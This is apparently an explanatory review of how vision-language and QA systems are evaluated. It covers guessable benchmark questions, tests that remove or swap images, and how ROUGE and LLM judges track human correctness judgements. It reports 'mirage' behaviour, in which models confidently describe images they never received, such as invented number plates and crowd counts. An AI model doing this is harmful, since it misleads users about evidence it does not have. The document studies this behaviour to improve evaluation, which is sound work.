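Some systems convert images to text and pass the text to a language model, which then has only the visual evidence that the description mentions. Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared this approach with image-based retrieval on 40 questions about a large company's earnings calls. Answering each question required both the call transcript and a slide, often one with a chart.

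In the text version, GPT-5 wrote a description of every slide, and the answering model received the relevant descriptions and passages of the transcript. In the image version, the answering model received the slides themselves. Another run of GPT-5 then compared the two answers to each question and picked a winner on each of six criteria.

When GPT-5 was also the answering model, the judge preferred the image version on correctness for 70% of the questions and the text version for 30%. The split was 80% to 20% on the accuracy of numbers and 90% to 10% on avoiding unsupported additions. The text version did worse even though GPT-5 had written its descriptions specifically to capture the labels and numbers.

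The advantage was smaller for most other models. The image version won 61% of the comparisons, averaged over all six criteria and six answering models. It won 52% for GPT-4.1 and was exactly even for GPT-5-mini.

These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the judge had to choose a winner even when both answers were right or both were wrong. When GPT-5 answered, the judge also found the image version clearer on every question, a more lopsided result than for correctness. Seeing a chart shouldn't make an answer's prose clearer every time, so the judge may have had a general preference for one set of answers that affected the other criteria too. The two versions also searched the documents with different embedding models, so the form of the slides was not the only difference.

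Lumer and colleagues did not report a similarity metric, so their study doesn't show whether such a metric would have reflected the image version's lead on numbers.

### Short answers

When the reference answers are short, text-only models can score far below other systems on similarity metrics too. *RAMQA* (2025) includes results for the language model BART on questions that need text passages or images as evidence. BART received only the question, while the comparison systems also received the evidence.

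| | BART, question only | Four systems with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, exact match | 15.4 | 49.5 to 69.7 |
| Text questions, word-overlap F1 | 18.4 | 56.9 to 74.1 |
| Image questions, exact match | 11.0 | 37.8 to 58.2 |
| Image questions, word-overlap F1 | 15.6 | 37.8 to 60.3 |

Word-overlap F1 is almost the same calculation as ROUGE-1 F1, and here the text-only model is far behind on both word-overlap F1 and exact match. Word-overlap F1 and exact match differ by at most eight points for each of these systems, which suggests that the answers are too short for a wrong one to get much partial credit.

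*TABQAWORLD* (2026) found something similar on questions about tables, which also tend to have short reference answers. It compared models that received each table as text, as an image or as both. Across these formats, ROUGE showed much the same pattern as accuracy, but BLEU was far less consistent, which the paper attributes to BLEU being harsh on short reference answers. The text versions of the tables contained the evidence, so the results test the metrics rather than the models' ability to guess. They support using ROUGE to compare systems when the answers are short, although the paper still advises caution with both metrics.

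The questions that most need an image may also have the shortest answers. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) examined questions about figures in documents. The caption contained the reference answer for 25 of the 34 questions written from captions, so a text-only model that received the caption had the evidence it needed for those 25. The caption contained the answer for none of the 35 questions that required reading the figure. Reference answers averaged 60 characters for the caption questions and 28 for the figure questions. A similarity metric should therefore be stricter on the figure questions, since a response has fewer ordinary words to match.

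However, a low similarity score doesn't prove that a model lacked the evidence or misread it. In *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks*, Jin, He and Yang (2025) gave general vision-language models 2D pictures of 3D scenes, along with a few example answers. On ScanQA, a set of questions about rooms, GPT-4o had a ROUGE score of 25.8, compared with 33.3 for an early system trained on the benchmark and 49.2 for the best such system. On METEOR, GPT-4o scored higher than the early system, 14.7 to 13.1. Jin and colleagues note that the 3D systems had trained on these benchmarks or similar tasks, and they consider text similarity too rigid for grading the answers. GPT-4o's low ROUGE score therefore reflects both what it missed in the pictures and differences in phrasing, much as it does in DriveBench.

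Accuracy avoids the phrasing problem, and by that measure text-only models sometimes keep up and sometimes fall far behind. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, found that fine-tuned text-only models could match or beat 3D models on a benchmark called SQA3D. By contrast, *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (2026) found that three newer methods answered 74% to 77% of questions correctly with the 3D scene and about 39% without it. On the harder half of the comparison, the paper's own method, HORN, beat the next best by 5.1 percentage points when both had the scene but by only 0.4 points when neither did, which is good evidence that its advantage came from the scene rather than better guessing.

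## Guessable questions and tests that remove the evidence

In the 3D study by Ma and colleagues, text-only models scored about as well as 3D models on accuracy, which gives no partial credit for phrasing. They did so because many of the questions were guessable, meaning a model could often answer them correctly from their wording and common patterns, without the evidence.

A high text-only score can therefore come from two separate faults. The metric may reward wrong answers, as ROUGE-1 does when it gives candidate A 0.90 even though the candidate names the wrong side of the chest. Or the question may be guessable. If 90 of the 100 patients in a test set have their effusion on the left, a text-only model that always answers "left" will score 90% even with a perfect grader, so a better metric can't fix this fault. To find guessable questions, researchers remove or change the evidence and see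 what happens to the answers.

### How much the image adds

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put guessability into a formula. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in which a fair coin toss counts as 1 bit. For an answer A, an image V and a question Q, the information that the image adds is:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after that person sees the image. If the X-ray shows clearly which side the effusion is on, the second term is zero. The image then adds 1 bit of information when the two sides are equally common, but only 0.47 bits when 90% of effusions are on the left.

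Ahmed and colleagues prove that this quantity is also the difference in training loss between the best model that ignores the image and the best model that uses it. When the training questions can be guessed without the image, learning to use the image therefore lowers the loss only slightly. Standard training sets also contain no examples where the image is blank or unrelated and the right response is to decline, so they don't train a model to decline.

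Nobody can calculate these bits exactly for real questions, so the researchers used a rough substitute. They gave five models questions from ten domains without the images, and at least one model was right on 46.1% of the questions. Adding the images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. The 46.1% somewhat overstates how guessable the questions are, since five models have five chances at a lucky guess.

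### Frontier models without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as an answer that confidently describes an image the model never received. They sent 200 questions about images to frontier models, mostly from 2025, with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates between 57% and 75% for 14 models on about 19,000 samples.

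A model can answer questions about an image correctly without seeing it. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six image or video benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Without it, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

The researchers then trained a model to guess answers without seeing the images. They fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. The model has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On questions held back from training, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen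 the test questions in its original training.

This result is better evidence about the benchmark than about radiology. The small model had seen 100,000 examples of how ReXVQA's right and wrong options tend to look, and presumably the radiologists had not. It could also write explanations that were as convincing as the reference ones and sometimes indistinguishable from them. A similarity metric would probably have given many of those explanations a high score, so the guessable options and the metric would both have favoured the small model.

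### Allowing for chance

Asadi and colleagues summarise their results with a mirage score:

Mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

The formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Their version of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, has 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that got 70% of them right with the image and guessed at random without it would have a mirage score of 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, even if the wording gave it no help. On five-option questions, where random guessing is right 20% of the time, the same model would score 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. Mirage scores are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks with different numbers of options, and a high score on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence that a model can answer them from their wording.

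A simple correction is to subtract the chance rate from both accuracies before dividing. The table shows the result for two five-option benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions), using the counts in *Mirage*. All figures are percentages, and the chance rate is 20%.

| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
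|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MicroVQA | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still keep more than half of their above-chance accuracy without the images, so the main finding holds for them. It is weaker for Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate of the three with images, which keeps between a quarter and a third. By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32 points on MicroVQA without the images and gained another 37 with them. This doesn't fit their statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images exceeded the accuracy that the images added.

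### Asking a model to guess

Benchmark builders often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out and keeping the usual prompt. When the prompt asked it to guess, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the usual prompt gave better results in 23 subjects, worse in five and the same in two.

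The researchers' explanation is that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it guesses openly. This fits their finding that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. However, they acknowledge that they did not examine what happens inside the model. The extra sentence might simply have made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Either way, a benchmark builder who relies on explicit guessing will leave in some guessable questions.

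### Deleting the guessable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing a particular set of models:

1. Run every model on the benchmark without the images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, and delete whatever it can answer.
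4. Score all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They applied B-Clean to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, skipping the optional step. It deleted between 74% (MedXpertQA-MM) and 77% (MicroVQA) of the questions on each benchmark. Luck explains a good part of this. If three models picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ of the questions, or 49%. The deletion rates were well above that, so B-Clean found many guessable questions, but it also threw out many that no model could reliably guess.

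The table gives each model's accuracy with images before and after cleaning, in per cent.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is worse than picking options at random. This can happen because B-Clean keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. If the model ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score 0.

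Cleaning also changed the order of the models on two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro, which now leads by 1.1 points. The new order means little, because a 1.1-point lead on 428 questions is about five answers. Asadi and colleagues advise against comparing the cleaned scores with those of models that were not used in the cleaning.

Ma and colleagues built their stricter benchmark, Real-3DQA, by filtering SQA3D, whose questions describe where someone is standing in a room and then ask about the surroundings. They fine-tuned a text-only version of each of three 3D models. On the unfiltered questions, the text-only version of LEO scored 50.6%, against 52.2% for the full model, and the text-only version of Chat-Scene scored 51.4%, against 57.2%. Both text-only versions beat two other 3D models, 3D-LLM (49.6%) and Chat-3D v2 (48.1%), but not the strongest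 one, GPT4Scene (63.3%).

The researchers deleted every question that a full model and its text-only version both answered correctly, for any of the three pairs, along with questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. This left 1,485 of the 3,519 questions. The two versions of LEO accounted for 1,197 deletions and GPT-4o-mini for only 112, which suggests that a general language model misses many patterns that a model can learn from the benchmark's own training questions.

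| Model | SQA3D | Real-3DQA |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-LLM | 49.6% | 10.4% |
| Chat-3D v2 | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| LEO | 52.2% | 19.1% |
| Chat-Scene | 57.2% | 22.1% |
| GPT4Scene | 63.3% | 36.9% |

### Why filtering lowers scores by construction

The filter would cause part of these large drops however the models reached their answers. Suppose a full model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, its text-only version answers 45, and both get 35 of the same questions right. Deleting those 35 questions removes 35 of the full model's right answers and none of its wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 50% to 23% (15 of 65), although the model hasn't changed.

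In general, if a is the full model's accuracy and b is the share of questions that both versions answer correctly, the score after filtering is:

(a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose we remove every question that both the full model and a text-only model answered correctly. The full model's accuracy on the remaining questions will be lower than before, unless it was perfect or no questions were removed. This happens even if the text-only model's right answers were pure luck. For example, if the full model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and the text-only model answers 45, we would expect them to share 22.5 correct answers by luck alone. Removing those questions would lower the full model's accuracy from 50% to about 35%.

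B-Clean doesn't have this particular problem. In the same example, it deletes all 45 questions that the text-only model got right, including ten that the full model got wrong. The full model then has 15 right out of 55, or 27%. If the text-only model's successes were pure luck, the deletions would remove the full model's right and wrong answers equally and leave its accuracy at about 50%. A drop in accuracy under B-Clean therefore shows that the deleted questions were easier for the full model than the rest, though this may be partly because some questions are easier both with and without the image.

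On Real-3DQA, the fairest evidence comes from models that the researchers did not use to filter out guessable questions. GPT4Scene's score fell by 26 points and Chat-3D v2's by 38. The filtering rule did not guarantee either drop, so both models probably depended on many of the same guessable questions.

Ma and colleagues also trained models to rely more on the scene by giving extra weight to answer words that a text-only model predicted poorly. Chat-Scene's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 33.9% on Real-3DQA but fell from 57.2% to 48.9% on the original SQA3D. Judged only by the original benchmark, the training would seem to have made the model worse.

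### Turning the viewpoint

Deleting guessable questions doesn't show that a model understands the room. Ma and colleagues therefore took 750 questions and rewrote each situation as if the person had turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The question stays the same, for example "What is on my right?", but the correct answer changes from a whiteboard to something else. Each question has four versions, and the viewpoint-rotation score is:

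Score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄) ÷ 4

Here Pₖ is the percentage of questions for which the model gets at least k of the four versions right. The researchers present this score as stricter than accuracy, but it equals accuracy. A question with three right versions counts towards P₁, P₂ and P₃, so it contributes three quarters, as it would to a plain average over the versions. A model scores 25% whether it gets all four versions right for a quarter of the questions or exactly one version right for every question.

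GPT4Scene, the best model, scored 18.2% overall. It got at least one of the four versions right for 55.5% of the questions, at least two for 14.3%, at least three for 2.5% and all four for 0.5%. A model with an independent 18.2% chance of getting each version right would get 55%, 15%, 2% and 0.1%. So knowing that GPT4Scene was right from one viewpoint barely helps predict whether it would be right from another, which is hard to reconcile with a stable picture of the room.

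### Removing the image from the same question

An average can also hide what the image does to individual answers. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, ran 20 vision-language models on 2,579 questions with images from Japan's licensing exams for health professions. Each model answered every question twice, with and without the images, which gives four possible outcomes. The researchers illustrate each one with an answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro:

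- **Right both times.** The question was which measurement defines the horizontal axis of a kidney-disease chart. The answer, protein in the urine, is textbook knowledge.
- **Right only with the image.** One curve on a graph of hormones in pregnancy showed repeated surges after birth, which identified it as prolactin. Without the graph, the model named a different hormone.
- **Right only without the image.** A 25-day-old baby was vomiting but gaining weight normally. From the text alone, the model correctly chose to lay her on her right side. With the scan, it thought it saw a twisted bowel and chose emergency surgery.
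- **Wrong both times.** A CT scan showed an enlarged right ventricle. The model named the right atrium with the scan and the left atrium without it.

The net effect of the image is the share of questions in the second group minus the share in the third. The table shows selected models, with all figures in per cent except the net effect, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Right both times | Right only with image | Right only without | Wrong both times | Net effect |
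|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.2 | 26.6 | 3.7 | 16.6 | +22.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.6 | 27.7 | 4.6 | 23.1 | +23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2 | 12.2 | 7.5 | 33.1 | +4.7 |
| Lingshu 32B (medical) | 31.7 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 48.2 | +7.5 |
| Hulu-Med 4B (medical) | 14.8 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 68.9 | +0.3 |
| Hulu-Med 14B (medical) | 24.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 56.8 | −1.0 |

Removing the image barely changed Hulu-Med 4B's overall accuracy, but it changed whether the model was right on 16% of the questions. The model might have been reading the images and being misled as often as helped, or it might not have been reading them at all. Xun and colleagues tested this with 185 questions whose answer options are themselves pictures, so the text can't help. Random guessing would score 20.4%. The commercial models averaged 58.6%, the medical models averaged 19.8%, and Hulu-Med 4B scored 13.5%. This is strong evidence that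 the medical models as a group got almost nothing from the pictures.

Without the images, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 20% of the questions, and Xun and colleagues counted every refusal as wrong. Leaving out the refused questions reduces the net effect of the images from 23 points to 12. The smaller figure understates the effect, because the models had mostly refused questions they couldn't guess. When the researchers asked GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini the refused questions again and allowed them to guess, both were right about 25% of the time, close to chance.

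Guessability also varied greatly within this benchmark. For the commercial models, seeing the images added 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 on the public health nurses' exam. Physicians' questions usually come with a detailed case history, which often points to the diagnosis without the scan. The nurses' questions mostly ask about charts, and the text seldom includes the charts' numbers.

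### Swapping the image

A missing image can trigger a refusal, as GPT-5 mini's answers show, so some researchers replace the image with a different one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) compared three versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to medical questions, one on text-only questions and the other on questions with images. The researchers tested the models on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks, showing each question with its own image, a plain grey image or a random image from the same benchmark.

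The researchers calculated two main measures. The visual reliance score is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the random one. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change when the random image replaces the right one, whether or not either answer is correct.

| Version | Accuracy | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% |
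| Trained on text only | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% |

Training with images raised accuracy by about nine questions out of 400 but lowered image sensitivity by about 34 questions. The most accurate version was therefore the one whose answers depended least on the image. Zafar and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is the same for a correct answer whether the model used the image or relied on the wording.

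Their conclusion that none of the 60.2% of answers that stayed the same depended on the image is too strong. Many questions about scans have a yes-or-no answer, so a random replacement image from the same benchmark will often have the same correct answer as the original. In those cases, a model that read both images perfectly would give the same answer twice. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a replacement X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite.

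Some of the findings for single benchmarks are also uncertain. On PathVQA, which uses microscope images of tissue, the version trained on text alone scored 65% with random images and 56% with the correct ones. This difference could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the correct images to 5 points better.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. On VQA-RAD, training with images raised visual reliance from 9 to 17 points while image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. This is possible because image sensitivity counts every changed answer. In visual reliance, changes from right to wrong cancel changes from wrong to right, and changes from one wrong answer to another don't count.

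*When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs' plain-language account of the study, describes a test that paired the question "Is the liver normal?" with a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal CT scan. The version trained with images flagged the mismatch and gave no firm answer. The version trained on text alone gave a warning that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, but then described the liver as normal anyway. The version trained with images produced the better response here, despite its lower image sensitivity overall.

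The kind of replacement image also matters. Ahmed and colleagues tested models with a blank image, an unrelated image and a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's scan. Training models to decline to answer in all three cases cut the share of mirages from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models still had most trouble with wrong images from the same domain. People find these hard too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images. The training also led one model to decline questions that did have the right image, between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs.

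### Questions that models cannot guess

Benchmarks can be made less guessable. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images and their original questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. Three drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and the fourth drew on the image alone. The tested models wrote free-form answers, which an LLM judge compared with reference answers.

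Without the images, six open-weight models answered only 1% to 9% of the questions correctly. With the images, the same models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly. No large group of questions could therefore be answered from the text alone.

Without the images, models scored only 5% to 9% even on the original questions, which came from existing benchmarks, some of them known for questions that models can guess. The new wording was therefore not the main reason for the low scores. A likelier reason is that the models had no options to choose from, since removing the options also lowered scores sharply in *DatBench*. Refusals may also have lowered the scores, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit.

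Rewriting the questions also made them harder to answer with the image. With the image, Phi-4 Multimodal scored 49.8% on the original questions and 10.0% on those written from the image alone, while its score without the image fell only from 5.2% to 3.0%. A low text-only score is therefore not enough to show that a question is good, because a question that nobody can answer would also score low. The reference answers need checking too, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of those that Gemini had written for the image-only questions, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three kinds.

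The study has one clear gap. Singla and colleagues ran no text-only test on the commercial models, which know more and might guess better.

### What the tests can show about one answer

Most of these results are averages, but someone reading a report on their own X-ray wants to know whether that particular answer came from the image. *Mirage* found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real and missing images, so the wording of an answer doesn't show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) infers this by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. The conclusion about a single answer depends on the comparison.

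| Test and result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, answer still right | This model could guess the question | Whether it used the image when it had it |
| Image removed, answer now wrong or refused | The image probably mattered | Whether a lucky guess explains the first answer |
| Image swapped for one with a different correct answer, answer unchanged | The answer did not depend on the feature that differs | Whether other parts of the image had any influence |
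| Image swapped in the same way, new answer also right | The answer depended on the image | Whether the model used the relevant part of it |
| Viewpoint rotated, all four answers right | The model tracks where things are in this scene | Whether it would do so in another scene |
| Question survives B-Clean | None of the models being compared answered it correctly without the image | Whether an answer given with the image is grounded |

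The first row is easy to misread, because a model that is right both with and without the image may still have used it. A radiologist could guess that a heavy smoker's scan shows lung damage and then confirm it by looking, and removing the image can't show whether the model did the same. A changed answer doesn't always mean that the image mattered either, because many models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same input. Running the test several times with the image and several times without it shows how much of the difference is noise.

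Swapping in an image with a different correct answer is the most informative test here. For example, a tester can ask "On which side is the small pleural effusion?" once with an X-ray that shows fluid on the left and once with another patient's X-ray that shows fluid on the right. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text can't be right both times. A model that picks a side at random is right on both X-rays a quarter of the time, and gets five such pairs in a row right about once in a thousand attempts.

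## How far similarity scores agree with human judgements of correctness

Researchers test whether a similarity score tracks correctness by asking people to mark answers right or wrong and comparing those judgements with the scores. Published results range from barely better than chance to about 90% agreement. Most of that variation comes from which answers each study used and what it compared them with.

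### Early results

Wang and colleagues marked five systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions and the quiz dataset TriviaQA, and released their judgements as a dataset called EVOUNA. They then used it to test three automatic graders: word matching, BERTScore and GPT-3.5 as an LLM judge. Word matching accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or, for one system with very short answers, if it was identical to it. BERTScore accepted any answer that scored at least 0.5.

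On Natural Questions, word matching agreed with people on 80% to 90% of answers, depending on the system. The range was 68% to 77% for BERTScore and 70% to 94% for GPT-3.5, while a second person agreed with the first about 96% of the time. On TriviaQA, word matching also agreed with people more often than BERTScore did for every system. BERTScore may have done worse because the researchers put the question in front of both texts, which adds identical words to each side, and because they chose 0.5 as the most natural cut-off without tuning it.

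Word matching often rejected correct answers but rarely accepted wrong ones. For example, it could not match "September 8, 2010" to the reference "8 September 2010".

### A pass mark of 0.3

Hallucination detectors are programs that flag answers a model has probably made up. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many count any answer that scores below 0.3 on ROUGE-L as a hallucination. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) still included thresholds on ROUGE-L and word-overlap F1 among the labelling methods it compared.

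*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this practice with human judgements. The researchers ran two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on about 11,600 factual questions from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), TriviaQA and SQuAD, with no documents to consult. They graded the answers using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and also using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Three people then marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The study counted refusals as wrong.

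In the table, precision is the share of answers flagged by the grader that people also marked wrong, and recall is the share of answers marked wrong by people that the grader also flagged. Agreement is corrected for chance, so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper reports only these ratios. The counts in the last three rows were calculated from the ratios and reproduce all of them.

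| | ROUGE-L below 0.3 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Agreement | 0.142 | 0.723 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 67 of 70 | 67 of 70 |
| Correct answers flagged | 100 of 130 | 24 of 130 |
| Same verdict as people | 97 of 200 | 173 of 200 |

ROUGE-L flagged as many wrong answers as the judge did, but it also marked 100 of the 130 correct answers wrong. Marking every answer correct would have matched the human judgements 130 times, more often than ROUGE-L did. The paper describes ROUGE in one passage as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, whereas its table and abstract report the opposite.

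The sample makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The two disagreed on at least 76 answers and at most 130. The lower limit holds because ROUGE-L flagged 76 more answers than the judge. The upper limit holds because they gave 270 correct verdicts in total, and only one of them can be correct when they disagree.

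Measured against the judge's verdicts instead of people's, ROUGE-L's precision across all three question sets was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama, well above the 0.40 in the human sample. But when ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, people still sided with the judge at least 79% of the time.

### Short references and long answers

The paper gives three examples of how ROUGE-L goes wrong:

- **Extra words.** Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference is "1813". The reply has 12 words, so its ROUGE-L is 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15, and it fails.
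- **Different words.** Asked for something a topographic map shows, a model answered "Elevation". The reference is "Relief", so the score is 0.
- **A wrong fact in matching words.** Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes". The reference is "24 episodes", so the score is 0.5 and the answer passes.

The last example is the same kind of error as candidate A's, but extra words were the most common cause of mistakes. If a correct answer of n words contains all m words of the reference in order, its ROUGE-L is 2m ÷ (m + n), which reaches 0.3 only if n is at most about 5.7m. The answer can therefore have at most five words if the reference has one, and eleven if it has two. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed, whether or not they were true.

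The prompt specified brief answers, but the models often gave longer ones. Adding five example questions with short answers such as "Paris" helped. On NQ-Open without examples, 24.2% of Llama's answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L and 43.2% under the judge. With examples, the figures were 28.1% and 29.2%. The gap narrowed partly because Llama did worse with the examples, refusing to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions, compared with 139 without them.

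### What the pass mark did to detector research

The study measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. If ROUGE-L is used to label answers as wrong, and it mostly fails long ones, a detector can score well just by flagging long answers.

The researchers tested this by using the number of words in an answer as a detector. On answers Mistral gave without examples, word count predicted the ROUGE-L labels with an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the best of the six published detectors. Against the judge's labels, word count scored only 0.64.

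Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length carries some information about truth. With examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted the judge's verdicts on Mistral's answers with an AUROC of 0.71, ahead of five of the six detectors. On Llama's answers the AUROC was 0.72, ahead of only two. The paper's claim that simple length measures rival elaborate detectors is therefore better supported for Mistral than for Llama.

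Perplexity, a detector based on the probability the model assigned to its own words, had the largest fall in AUROC. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, it scored 0.852 with ROUGE-L's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower number. Guessing scores 0.5, so Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

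Three of the six detectors scored higher on Llama's answers, on average, when the judge supplied the labels, although the paper concludes that performance dropped steeply for all methods.

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. Measured against ROUGE-L's labels on NQ-Open, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. The paper presents this as a way to manipulate ROUGE scores, but repetition lowers ROUGE-L when the reference is short. An eight-word answer that contains both words of a two-word reference scores 0.40, while the same answer written twice scores 0.22 and fails. Repetition probably moved more correct answers into the "hallucination" group and made any detector that responds to length more likely to flag them.

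On ELI5, where reference answers are paragraphs, repetition raised ROUGE-L instead.

### Scores without a pass mark

A metric can rank answers well even if a particular pass mark works badly for it. *The Illusion of Progress* also reports how often several metrics scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The judge decided which answers were correct, and the figures are averages over the three question sets. SummaC checks whether one text follows from another, and UniEval is a model trained to rate generated text.

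| Metric | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, with examples | Mistral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| SummaC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| UniEval | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

ROUGE-L is the best metric in three of the four columns and a close second in the other. It scored a correct answer above a wrong one between 83% and 92% of the time, which is respectable for a metric that only counts words. The paper summarises the table as showing limited alignment for all metrics, but much of ROUGE-L's poor result in the human check came from the 0.3 cut-off and the choice of sample.

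BLEU agreed least with human judgements, probably because most answers score about zero against a reference of one or two words. BERTScore trailed ROUGE-L throughout, as it had word matching in EVOUNA, probably because it gives partial credit even to a wrong name or date.

These figures depend on the judge's verdicts being right. In the human sample, 24 of the judge's 27 errors were correct answers it had rejected.

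### Counting only the words of the reference

If extra words cause most of the errors, one remedy is to ignore them. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* did this with word recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the candidate. Annotators judged 961 of 1,200 answers from four models correct and the rest wrong. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the annotators' judgements.

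| Metric | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.61 |
| Word recall | 0.60 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.39 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 |
| Exact match | 0.27 |

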